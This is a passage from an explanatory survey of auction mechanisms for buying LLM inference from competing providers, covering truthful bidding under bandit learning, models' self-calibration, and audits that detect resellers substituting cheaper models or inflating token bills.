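| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 |

EA-RAM beat the best baseline on all six datasets, but by half a point or less on four of them. The best baseline was FrugalGPT on GSM8K and EmbedLLM on the other five. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as a judge on GSM8K and MBPP, and EA-RAM lost the least welfare regardless of how much weight the judgments had.

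Like the tests of IEMAS, these tests didn't include a provider that tried to cheat. The providers also knew nothing that a hub couldn't have known, because they learned from the same kind of data. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) ranks models by the same formula, but the router makes both predictions itself from the internal activations of a small model that reads the question. An auction is useful only if providers know something more than the router can predict. To see how much such knowledge could help, Chen and colleagues gave providers information that real ones would have to get from another source. They mixed the correct verdict into each provider's prediction with a weight of 20%, and the MMLU score rose from 78.5 to 94.3.

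EA-RAM saves the hub some work. With 11 models on MBPP, prediction and evaluation took the hub 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.38 for EmbedLLM, and the hub didn't have to train a new predictor whenever a model joined. However, EA-RAM sends every prompt to every provider, including those that lose. Chen and colleagues propose that providers pay what they owe from a reserve funded in advance, but their theory doesn't cover capped penalties.

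### How well do models know their own chances?

A truthful mechanism can reveal only what a provider believes. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 software problems from SWE-bench Lite in one attempt, and how many tokens they would use. They then simulated an auction in which each model, on its own, faced a random price between $0 and $1, with a $2 penalty for failure. The hub derived the bids from the models' predictions. The last two columns give the profit per task in dollars.

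| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens | Profit | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 0.080 | 0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 0.064 | 0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 0.303 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 0.006 | 0.385 |
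| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 0.007 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 0.050 | 0.375 |

Only the two Claude models predicted success better than a constant guess equal to the overall success rate. Five of the six models were too pessimistic on average, which cost them money. GPT-5.2 predicted a success rate of 63.2%, so it needed a price of at least $1.16 just to cover the expected penalty, and no auction offered that much. At its actual success rate, it would have needed about $0.48. It won 5.4% of its auctions, while Gemini, which was overconfident, won 84.6% and earned the most.

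All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same bias in every model it tested on coding tasks. Predicting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than half as expensive for most models.

Some of the error in Fradkin and Krishnan's test may come from its design. The models made their predictions from the problem statement and the test commands, but in the actual runs they had a shell, feedback from the tests and several rounds of revision. All six models have newer successors. Instead of asking its model, a provider can keep records and train a separate predictor, as Chen and colleagues did.

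Showing a model its record can make its self-reports more accurate without raising its profit. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model its own results on the other tasks, the average gap between stated and actual success fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. A record shows how often a model succeeds, but bidding well requires predicting which tasks it will fail.

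Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, correct the predictions from outside. Their system, developed at the University of Birmingham, splits a question into steps and asks each candidate model for its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do a step. A calibrator trained on public benchmarks finds tasks similar to the step and adjusts the stated confidence to match how often models succeeded on such tasks. If the system can check answers, for example with unit tests, a second calibrator keeps adjusting as results come in. The step goes to the model with the highest

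(calibrated confidence)<sup>γ</sup> − β × (normalized price and delay)

where γ, at most 1, makes differences near certainty count for less, and β sets the weight on cost.

The models here were overconfident. Calibration cut Grok 4.1's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.222 to 0.023. The accuracy figures show that the auction depended on calibration.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
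|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. The calibrated results call for some caution because AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and because 1.2 points of the MMLU-Pro score came from telling the second calibrator which answers were right.

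Zhou and colleagues don't prove that reports will be truthful, and they have no payment rule for which they could prove it. Agora's models belong to one system and gain nothing by winning. If independent providers supplied the confidence figures, each could look for the number that the calibrator rates highest and report it every time. The second calibrator would eventually detect this, but only where the system can check answers, and a provider could start again under a new name.

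### Mistakes and lies

Suppose B claims 0.9 because it believes that figure. It wins, receives 4 on success, pays 6 on failure and loses 1 on average, just as if it had lied. The hub therefore doesn't have to work out B's motives. One failed request is little evidence of them, and even a long run of failures would show only that the claim was wrong.

Paying by outcome therefore rewards providers for estimating their own quality accurately as well as for reporting it honestly. Chen and colleagues prove individual rationality, meaning that a provider doesn't expect to lose by taking part, only according to the provider's own estimate. An honest but overconfident provider can therefore lose money on every batch of requests. The pool also loses 1 each time B takes a request that A should have served.

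An agent's uncertainty about itself can do more damage under other rules. *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers agents that submit jobs to one machine with a common deadline. A truthful mechanism completes as many jobs as possible when each agent knows the length of its own job, but no mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the best result when agents are even slightly unsure. Clients that request answers of unpredictable length are in a similar position.

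If B is overconfident, it wins requests and loses money, which gives it a reason to revise its estimate. Underconfidence is harder to detect. If A mistakenly believes that its chance is 0.7, B wins instead, the client's gain falls from 5 to 4, and A forgoes its profit. Because A then receives no requests, it has no results that could correct its belief, unless the hub sends it some as a test.

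## Can reports stay truthful while costs and quality are still being learnt?

When a hub has to learn how good providers are, it gets results only from the ones it picks, so it can't measure how well the others would have answered.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The hub has to explore, by trying providers with little data, and exploit, by using the one that looks best. Regret is the cumulative loss of welfare compared with choosing providers with all costs and qualities known from the start.

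A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It scores each provider by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as results come in, and picks the provider with the highest score. A little-tested provider therefore keeps getting requests as long as it might still be the best. If all reports are honest, regret over T requests grows roughly as √T.

### How a report changes what the hub learns

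In the previous section's example, provider A's answers are worth 9 on average and cost it 3, while provider B's are worth 6 and cost it 1, so A contributes 6 per request and B contributes 5. Each provider now reports only its cost, once, at the start, and the hub learns the value of the answers from results. The hub already has a good estimate for A, but it has tried B only a few times and puts the value of B's answers at 6.8, including the bonus.

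If both report honestly, A's score is 9 − 3 = 6 and B's is 6.8 − 1 = 5.8. A wins, receives its critical payment of 9 − 5.8 = 3.2 and profits by 0.2. B gets no requests, so the hub keeps overrating it and A's payment stays at 3.2.

Now suppose A reports a cost of 3.6. Its score drops to 5.4, B gets the next requests, and the hub gradually learns that B's answers are worth less than it had estimated. Once B's credit falls below 6.4, A wins again and receives at least 3.6 per request. If B serves 100 of 1,000 requests in the meantime, A earns at least 900 × 0.6 = 540, compared with 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 if it had reported honestly. The pool loses 100, because A would have contributed 1 more on each request that B served.

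For any single request, A's best report is still 3, because the report can't change the payment for that request. But over a whole run, A's report helps decide which providers the hub tests, and the test results set A's later payments.

### What truthfulness costs

The hub might try to remove this incentive by working out one payment for the whole run. Auction theory prescribes the amount, up to a constant that the provider can't influence. If a provider reports a cost of b, the hub should pay it

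payment = b × n(b) + ∫ n(u) du

where n(u) is the number of requests the provider would have served if it had reported u, and the integral runs from b to the highest possible cost. For a single request this is just the critical payment.

The hub can't calculate n(u) for reports that A didn't make. If A had reported 3.6, B would have served some of the requests, and the number A won afterwards would have depended on how well B answered them. B never wrote those answers, so the hub can't measure their quality.

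Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, identified this obstacle in online advertising. Each advertiser has a private value for a click, and the platform learns how often users click on each advertisement by showing it. The mechanism must make honest bidding each advertiser's best choice, whatever the others bid and whichever users click. They proved, under mild technical conditions, that a mechanism for two advertisers that makes no random choices can meet this requirement only if it separates exploration from exploitation. If the result of a round can affect which advertisement is shown later, the platform must have chosen that round's advertisement without using the bids.

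The simplest mechanism of this kind gives each agent a turn for a fixed number of rounds, M, and then relies on the resulting estimates. Exploration costs an amount proportional to M. The estimates are off by about 1/√M, and this error can cost up to T/√M over the remaining rounds. The total,

M + T/√M

is smallest when M is about T<sup>2/3</sup>, and regret is then also about T<sup>2/3</sup>. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins proved that no mechanism that separates the two activities has a better worst-case rate.

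For a million requests, ignoring constants, T<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 units of regret and √T is 1,000, where one unit is the most that a single request can be worth. The hub therefore loses about 1% of the maximum possible value at the first rate and 0.1% at the second. The gap is wider when the best agent is clearly better than the others, because an ordinary bandit algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, while the regret of a mechanism that separates exploration still grows as a power of T.

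Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same rate for lost revenue. They call the extra factor of T<sup>1/6</sup>, which is 10 for a million rounds, the "price of truthfulness". The factor remains even if the auction is allowed a small probability of not being truthful. This is partly because the price the winner pays depends on the runner-up. A good bandit algorithm gives most rounds to the winner, so it may learn too little about the runner-up to set that price accurately.

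Their own explore-then-exploit auction lets bidders submit a new bid in every round, which would be useful for inference because a provider's cost changes with load.

With more than two agents, the welfare bound needs the further assumption that changing one agent's bid never moves a round from one rival to another. Both lower bounds come from theorems about selling advertising space, although a hub buying inference would lack the same kind of information.

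The bounds also cover worst cases, such as agents that are almost tied. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) presents a deterministic, truthful mechanism whose regret grows only logarithmically. A hub can reach this rate by ignoring differences below a fixed margin, because it then needs few tests. But if two providers differ by slightly less than the margin, the hub may lose that difference on every later request.

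### Changing reports at random

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) avoids needing the missing information by sometimes acting on a different report. In a version for providers, the hub has a small probability μ of replacing each reported cost with a higher one drawn at random. It then runs its learning algorithm once on the resulting reports. The hub pays every provider its original reported cost for each request it serves, plus a large bonus per request if the hub raised that provider's report.

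Suppose A reports its true cost of 3, its critical payment would be 4, the maximum cost is 10 and μ is 1%. In 99% of cases the hub uses the report unchanged and pays A 3, so A makes no profit. In the other 1%, the hub replaces the report with a random number between 3 and 10, which is below 4 one time in seven. A then still wins and receives a bonus of (10 − 3)/0.01 = 700. This happens once in 700 cases, so the bonus adds 1 to A's average payment, bringing it to 4. The hub therefore pays the right amount on average without working out what would have happened at every other report.

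The method works with any learning algorithm that never gives a provider fewer requests for reporting a lower cost. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins built such an algorithm for the advertising problem, with regret of about √T. Under the method, an agent does best by reporting honestly, on average over the platform's random draws, whatever the others bid and whichever users click. An honest agent also never makes a loss.

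The drawback is that payments vary enormously. The hub makes its draw once for the whole run, so A would usually serve every request at cost and very occasionally receive a huge bonus. A smaller μ disturbs the assignments less but makes the bonus larger and rarer. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins cite a later proof that no method of this general kind can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. A provider that dislikes risk, or doubts that the hub would pay the bonus, may prefer a market with steadier payments.

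*Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to LLM providers. A hub learns how the value of each provider's answers depends on features of the query. It aims to maximize the client's gain, so it subtracts each provider's virtual cost from that value instead of the reported cost. It keeps a list of active providers, tests them in turn and drops those whose scores are clearly too low.

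Patra and colleagues state that honesty is each provider's best choice on average over the hub's draws, and that regret grows as √T. Regret also followed √T in their simulations with four providers, averaged over 40 runs. The simulations used synthetic data and didn't test whether a provider could gain by lying.

The random draw leaves a small incentive to lie. Babaioff and colleagues warn that altering reports also changes how often an agent wins, so the bonus has to match the altered rule. They achieve this by sometimes redrawing a report they have already changed, but Patra and colleagues draw only once. In the example, if B's report stays fixed, A could then report a cost of 0 and raise its average profit from 1 to about 1.02. The bonus would compensate A as if it served every request, but the draw would occasionally take a request away and save A the cost of serving it. This flaw is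 minor because the gain shrinks as μ does.

Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), a different team from the one behind EA-RAM, raise two more serious objections in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*. Patra and colleagues' proof treats the hub's estimates of quality as independent of the reports, but the hub tests only active providers, and the reports help determine which providers are active. The proof also relies on the claim that a provider that lowers its report stays active at least as long. Chen, Feng and Zhao point out that a lower report can raise the top score and push other providers off the list, so the proof needs a weaker claim about who stays active.

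A used the same kind of influence when it reported 3.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proof doesn't establish that the mechanism is exactly truthful, though it may still be approximately truthful. The public listing for the full paper by Patra and colleagues shows only the February 2026 version, which predates these objections.

Chen and colleagues also question measuring regret with virtual costs. These costs include a correction that depends on how likely different costs are, so the resulting regret isn't an actual loss to the client, the providers or the pool. Chen and colleagues aim for welfare in their own mechanisms.

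### Freezing the estimates

In Chen and colleagues' model, each provider reports its cost once, and requests come in several known kinds. A provider may be good at one kind and poor at another, so the hub has to learn a value for each pairing of provider and request kind.

The explore-then-commit mechanism starts with a test phase, in which the hub picks providers without looking at their reports and pays each one the highest possible cost. The hub then stops updating its estimates of each provider's value. It scores providers on each later request by subtracting their reported cost from their estimated value, and gives the request to the provider with the highest score. That provider receives the critical payment, which is the highest cost it could have reported and still been chosen. If no provider has a positive score, the hub doesn't assign the request.

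A provider can't influence the estimates, so the rest of the run is a series of one-round auctions. Honesty is a dominant strategy in each, and an honest provider never loses money. This holds even if the estimates are mistaken. If testing had put the value of B's answers at 4 instead of 6, the client would pay A more, 9 − (4 − 1) = 6 per request, but that payment would still not depend on what A reported, as long as A won.

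Regret is about (ng)<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> for n providers, g kinds of request and T requests, apart from constants and logarithms. UCB with honest reports achieves √(ngT). With ten providers, 20 kinds of request and a million requests, the formulas give about 58,000 and 14,000. A pool with many specialised providers therefore has much higher regret under either rule.

Once the estimates are frozen, the hub also ignores everything that happens after the tests. A provider could answer well during the test phase and then switch to a cheaper model without getting fewer requests or a lower payment for each one. The truthfulness proof covers cost reports but not hidden actions like this.

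In Chen and colleagues' other mechanism, frozen-payment UCB, the hub runs a shorter test phase of about √T requests, again without looking at reports, and uses the results to fix its prices. It then keeps learning which provider to pick, but its prices don't change. If providers are honest, regret is about √T.

A provider can no longer change its own price, but its report still affects how often the hub picks it, and the price may be wrong. Suppose A's answers are valued at 8.8 in the tests and B's at 6.9. A's frozen price is then 8.8 − (6.9 − 1) = 2.9, which is less than its cost of 3. If later results show that A is the better provider, the hub keeps picking it and A loses 0.1 each time. A would do better to report a cost so high that the hub picks B.

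For a million requests, the test phase lasts about 1,000 requests, and prices based on it are off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03 on a scale where the highest cost is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that a provider can gain at most about this much per request by lying, as long as the best choice for each kind of request has a large enough lead. Over the whole run, the gain can add up to about T<sup>3/4</sup>, or 32,000, which is some 30 times the regret of 1,000. The regret figure holds only if providers don't lie to get this gain.

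A better formula for the frozen prices wouldn't help, because Chen and colleagues prove that any mechanism with prices frozen in this way and regret of about √T must leave a possible gain from lying of about T<sup>3/4</sup>. A longer test phase of T<sup>2/3</sup> requests would reduce that gain to T<sup>2/3</sup> but raise regret to the same level. Explore-then-commit has the same regret and leaves no gain from lying.

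Chen and colleagues simulated three providers and three kinds of request. They also searched a grid of possible reports for strategic ones and measured the regret these caused. The search gave providers an unrealistic advantage, because their reports could depend on random results that hadn't happened yet.

| Requests | Frozen payments, honest reports | Frozen payments, strategic reports | Explore-then-commit, honest reports |
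|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 502 | 3,289 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

At a million requests, explore-then-commit has about ten times the regret, much as the rough calculation predicted. Strategic reports did serious damage only in the shorter runs, where the frozen prices were less accurate. The two averages that show this damage are very uncertain, with standard errors of 324 and 226.

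The simulated market was also easy because the best provider led by at least 0.25 on every kind of request, so small pricing errors seldom gave anyone a reason to change the outcome. On the same scale, A leads B by only 0.1. The table shows only welfare, and a provider may profit from a lie that leaves welfare unchanged.

### When providers are learning their costs too

So far, we have assumed that each provider knows its own cost. It may not know this for a new kind of task, because the cost depends on how long the answers are, and the models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested badly underestimated their own token use. Rontogiannis and colleagues let providers learn their average costs while the hub learns each provider's quality. Their platform is meant for a client with many similar queries and a reliable way of grading the answers, such as automated tests for code.

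All providers bid before each query arrives. The hub grades every answer from 0 to 1 and keeps an average for each provider. After m answers, it allows for an error of

β(m) = √[ln(2π²Nm²/3δ) / 2m]

where N is the number of providers and δ is the chance of error that the hub accepts over the whole run. With four providers and a δ of 5%, β is about 0.28 after 100 answers and 0.035 after 10,000.

The client sets a minimum average quality. A provider remains eligible as long as its average score plus β reaches this threshold, so the hub excludes it only when the evidence against it is strong. Among the eligible providers, the hub normally picks the one with the lowest

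bid − c<sub>max</sub> × β(m)

where c<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible cost of a query. The subtracted amount is a confidence bonus that favours providers with few results. The winner receives the lowest adjusted bid among its eligible rivals plus its own bonus, up to a maximum of c<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose c<sub>max</sub> is 10. A bids 4 and has a β of 0.05, while B bids 7 and has a β of 0.2. Their adjusted bids are 3.5 and 5, so A wins and receives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. An ordinary second-price auction would have paid A 7. The payment is lower here because B's larger bonus makes B a stronger competitor.

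The hub also guarantees every eligible provider a minimum number of queries, which grows more slowly than the total number of queries. If any provider is below its minimum, the hub ignores the bids, picks one of the providers below their minimum at random and pays it c<sub>max</sub>. These exploration queries, which the client pays for, help the hub estimate quality and providers estimate their costs.

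An honest bid here is the provider's average cost so far. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that when a provider does not know how many queries will follow or its rivals' quality and costs, no other strategy guarantees it a higher profit, calculated from its own cost estimates. In the worst case, the current query is the last one, so the provider faces a single second-price auction and does best to bid its estimated cost.

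This is much weaker than a dominant strategy. A's report of 3.6 in the earlier example would also seem unwise if the client might leave after one request, because A would give up a certain profit for a later gain that might never come. But the platform is designed for clients with many queries, so a provider would have good reason to expect more of them. Rontogiannis and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that, even if providers know the number of queries, a provider's gain per query from deviating alone shrinks towards zero over a long run, with high probability. They leave open which bidding strategies would form an exact equilibrium in that case.

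As with EA-RAM, the guarantee covers only estimated profit, so an honest provider can still lose money while its cost estimate is too low.

Rontogiannis and colleagues ran two tests with 70,000 simulated queries each, repeated 30 times. One used mathematics questions from GSM8K and nine small Llama and Qwen models, three of which met the quality threshold. The other used science questions from GPQA and four models, two of which met the threshold. The simulated providers bid honestly. The researchers took the answers from a public collection of recorded outputs and, like Artola Velasco and colleagues, estimated costs from listed prices by assuming a 25% margin.

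The table compares payments with the listed price of the cheapest qualified provider. The first three rows cover the last pass through each set of questions, and the last row gives the level that payments should approach in a very long run.

| | GPQA (close competition) | GSM8K (weak competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent to the cheapest qualified provider | 97% | 96% |
| Payment without exploration | 12% below listed price | 37% above |
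| Payment including exploration | 10% below | 51% above |
| Long-run payment | about 6% below | about 71% above |

On GPQA, the cheapest qualified provider had an average cost of $43.0 per million queries. Its only qualified rival had an average cost of $50.7, below the winner's listed price of $53.8. On GSM8K, the qualified rivals' costs were well above the winner's listed price.

Payments were still below their long-run levels after 70,000 queries, partly because rivals with few results had large bonuses, and the client pays more as those bonuses shrink. The figures also understate the cost of exploration over the whole run, because the hub explored more often at the beginning and the last pass covers only 546 queries on GPQA and 1,319 on GSM8K.

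Learning was also slow. The cheapest qualified provider became the most used after about 10,000 queries on GSM8K and 30,000 on GPQA. The hub took about 11,000 queries to exclude one unqualified model on GPQA that was only 3.7 percentage points below the threshold. A client with a few thousand queries would pay for much of the exploration and see little of the benefit.

### The mechanisms compared

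The rates below leave out constants and logarithms. The advertising mechanisms appear because the others build on them.

| Mechanism | What is private | What the hub learns | When honesty is best | Regret over T requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then exploit (Devanur and Kakade) | Value of a click | Click rates | Always | T<sup>2/3</sup>, in lost revenue |
| Random changes to bids (Babaioff and colleagues, 2010) | Value of a click | Click rates | On average over the platform's draws | T<sup>1/2</sup> |
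| Random changes to reported costs (Patra and colleagues) | Provider's cost | Quality, by features of the query | On average over the hub's draws, but the proof has gaps | T<sup>1/2</sup>, measured with virtual costs |
| Explore-then-commit (Chen and colleagues) | Provider's cost | Quality, by kind of request | Always | T<sup>2/3</sup> |
| Frozen-payment UCB (Chen and colleagues) | Provider's cost | Quality, by kind of request | Approximately, with a possible gain from lying of T<sup>3/4</sup> in total | T<sup>1/2</sup> if reports are honest |
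| Auction with a quality threshold (Rontogiannis and colleagues) | Provider's cost, which the provider is still learning | Average quality | In the worst case for the provider's estimated profit | About T<sup>2/3</sup> queries sent to the wrong provider, at the best setting for payments |

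## How can providers be kept from delivering less than they promised?

As the three-provider example showed, a truthful auction doesn't stop A, once it has won, from running a compressed copy of the model to save 2, or from inflating its token count. The auction may even favour cheats. Suppose A plans to do the work properly at a cost of 4, while B, which would spend 7 to do it properly, plans to use a small model that costs 3. B truthfully reports a cost of 3 and beats A.

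Payments that depend on whether an answer succeeds reduce the temptation to underdeliver, but many answers are hard to judge. For those, the hub or the client has to inspect the work in some other way or make future business depend on its quality.

### How often does it happen?

Most of the field evidence concerns resellers, which pass requests on to a model running elsewhere. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial services that sell many companies' models through one interface. It found services that silently substituted models, lost conversation history or charged amounts that differed from the published prices.

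Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three unofficial resellers between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by comparing its answers to set questions with those of known models. Of the 24 models on offer, 11 failed the check. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Four of the 11 failures pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Those substitutions are unlikely to save a reseller money, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often resellers cheat for profit.

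Passing the check didn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning. Price didn't predict how much accuracy a reseller lost.

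The more recent *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed measurably from the official service's at seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices, and at two of the ten that didn't. With groups this small, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven.

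Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Anthropic charges $8 per million new input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At that price, 60,000 extra tokens would add $0.48 to one request. Wu and colleagues could compare bills with account balances at six resellers. All six charged for the tokens they reported, including the unexplained extra tokens at one of them. The resellers may have added hidden instructions to the prompts or just inflated the count, but the tests can't show which.

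Neither study chose its resellers at random, so these figures don't give a rate for the whole market, but they show that a client can't assume honest delivery.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose A gains g by cheating on a request, and the hub audits each request with probability q after A has delivered the answer. The audit never makes a mistake, and a provider that fails it ends up worse off by F than if it had served the request honestly. Cheating changes A's expected profit by

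(1 − q)g − qF

A has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which requires

F ≥ g(1 − q)/q

At an audit rate of 1%, F must be at least 99g. With g = 2, that is 198, as much as A earns by serving 66 requests honestly. The fine itself has to be at least 200, because it must also cancel the 2 that A saved.

More frequent audits allow smaller fines but cost more. The last column assumes that each audit reruns the request at a cost of 4.

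| Audit rate | Smallest loss F | Smallest fine | Audit cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 18 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 4.00 |

The hub can't collect more than the provider has deposited. If A can deposit only 20, the hub has to audit at least one request in ten. A deposit can cover several requests at once, but it has to grow with their number. Suppose A has 100 requests awaiting a possible audit at the 1% rate, and loses its whole deposit if any of them fails an audit. If A cheats on all 100, it gains 200 and is caught 63% of the time, so the deposit must be at least 315.

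Real audits also make mistakes. Let d be the probability that an audit catches a cheat, and a the probability that it wrongly fails an honest answer. Cheating raises A's chance of a fine from qa to qd, so the hub needs

fine ≥ g/[q(d − a)]

At the smallest such fine, an honest provider expects to lose

q × a × fine = ga/(d − a)

per request. The audit rate cancels out, because rarer audits produce fewer false alarms but require larger fines. If audits catch every cheat but wrongly fail 5% of honest answers, an honest A expects to lose 0.105 per request, or 3.5% of its profit. At a 1% audit rate, this loss takes the form of a fine of about 211 once in every 2,000 requests. A provider that earns only 0.1 per request would do better to leave the pool, even though it never cheats. Those that stay would truthfully add the expected fines to their reported costs, so clients would pay for some of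 the false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of detection tests on services whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. By the formula, an honest provider's expected loss would be 3.3% of g under LLMmap and 6.1% under Model Equality Testing. Each verdict requires many queries, so g here is the gain from cheating throughout a batch.

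### What each kind of check can show

| Check | What a pass establishes | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The promised model gives the same results, apart from rounding | Up to a second run on another machine with the same model | Cheating on unchecked requests, or with the checker's help |
| Cryptographic proof | The answer came from the promised computation | Often hours per answer | Bad answers from the right model |
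| Trusted hardware | An approved program ran in a protected part of a chip | Special hardware, but little extra computation | Flaws in the chip, and changes to the answer after it leaves |
| Statistical tests | Many answers together look like the promised model's | Typically a few hundred queries | Rare or subtle substitutions |
| Scoring by other nodes | The scorers rate the answer highly | Running one or more small models | Padded bills, and errors that the scorers share |

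Cryptographic proofs give the strongest assurance, because the client doesn't need to trust the provider, another checker or a chip manufacturer. But according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, producing one takes several orders of magnitude more computation than the answer itself. (This team is not the one behind WWW.Serve.)

Any method needs evidence from a source the provider doesn't control. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that providers could defeat all three of the recent token-count auditing systems it studied, because the systems only checked the provider's own records against one another. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* points out that an intermediary that forwards requests can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, and argues that detection alone can't solve this problem.

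Statistical tests need only the text of the answers, and they now cost little to run. A provider can make them less effective by substituting a cheaper model for only part of its traffic, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ most. In simulations, it caught 95% of resellers that diverted as little as 15% of requests.

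*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any randomness setting. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU. When a cheaper model handled 10% of requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

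A hub could require two failed audits before fining a provider. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to at most 0.5%, but it would also reduce a detection rate of 69% to 48%. Errors may not be independent, though, because an honest provider that runs the model in an unusual but legitimate way could fail the test repeatedly.

### Rechecking an answer in one pass

VeriLLM greatly reduces the computing time needed for recomputation. A provider has to generate an answer one token at a time, but a checker already has the finished answer, so it can run the model on the prompt and answer together, processing all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill.

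The system divides a model's layers among groups of machines. In each group, a lottery that anyone can verify but nobody can predict picks one machine to serve the request and several to check it. The serving machine publishes a digital fingerprint of its intermediate results, so it can't change them later. Each checker recomputes its group's layers and publishes a fingerprint of its own results before it sees the serving machine's. The lottery then selects a few positions where the machines must reveal their numbers. A program on a blockchain compares the numbers, allows for rounding differences between types of hardware, and pays or fines the machines, all of which have put down deposits.

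A provider might try to get around this by generating the answer with a small model and then running the large model over it once, which would produce convincing intermediate results. The checkers therefore also compare the answer's tokens with those the large model would have chosen.

Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the firm Gradient, estimate that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. Their timings suggest a somewhat higher figure. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the checkers' parallel pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. If three checkers each did that much work, they would add about 8% to the machine time. Verification can take relatively more work when prompts are long. In the coding request, the provider has 9,000 of the 10,000 prompt tokens in its cache and would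 prefill only 1,000, but a checker without that cache would have to process the whole prompt and the answer.

Even at 8%, a hub could check every request, and small fines would then be enough. With Wang and colleagues' chosen thresholds, the comparison caught 99.85% of cheating and wrongly failed 1.9% of honest runs. At those rates, a fine of 2.04 would deter A from cheating to save 2. An honest A would be fined about once in 53 requests, or 0.04 per request on average.

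The paper gives two different conditions for security. One is that every request has at least one honest checker. The other is that most checkers in the whole network are honest, even if the few assigned to a particular request are not. If 30% of the checkers in a large network are dishonest, a random group of three has a dishonest majority 21.6% of the time, but all three are dishonest only 2.7% of the time.

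However, the one-honest-checker condition gives weaker protection than it sounds, because two other checkers can outvote the honest one. To expose a false answer they approved, the honest checker would have to submit a cryptographic proof of the error, and the paper describes such proofs as impractical for large models.

An honest provider that a bad group rejects has an easier remedy, because it can appeal to a larger group. In the paper's example, a provider loses 2 if it accepts the rejection, ends up with 6 if it wins an appeal, and loses 10 if the appeal fails. With a probability p of winning, an appeal is worthwhile if

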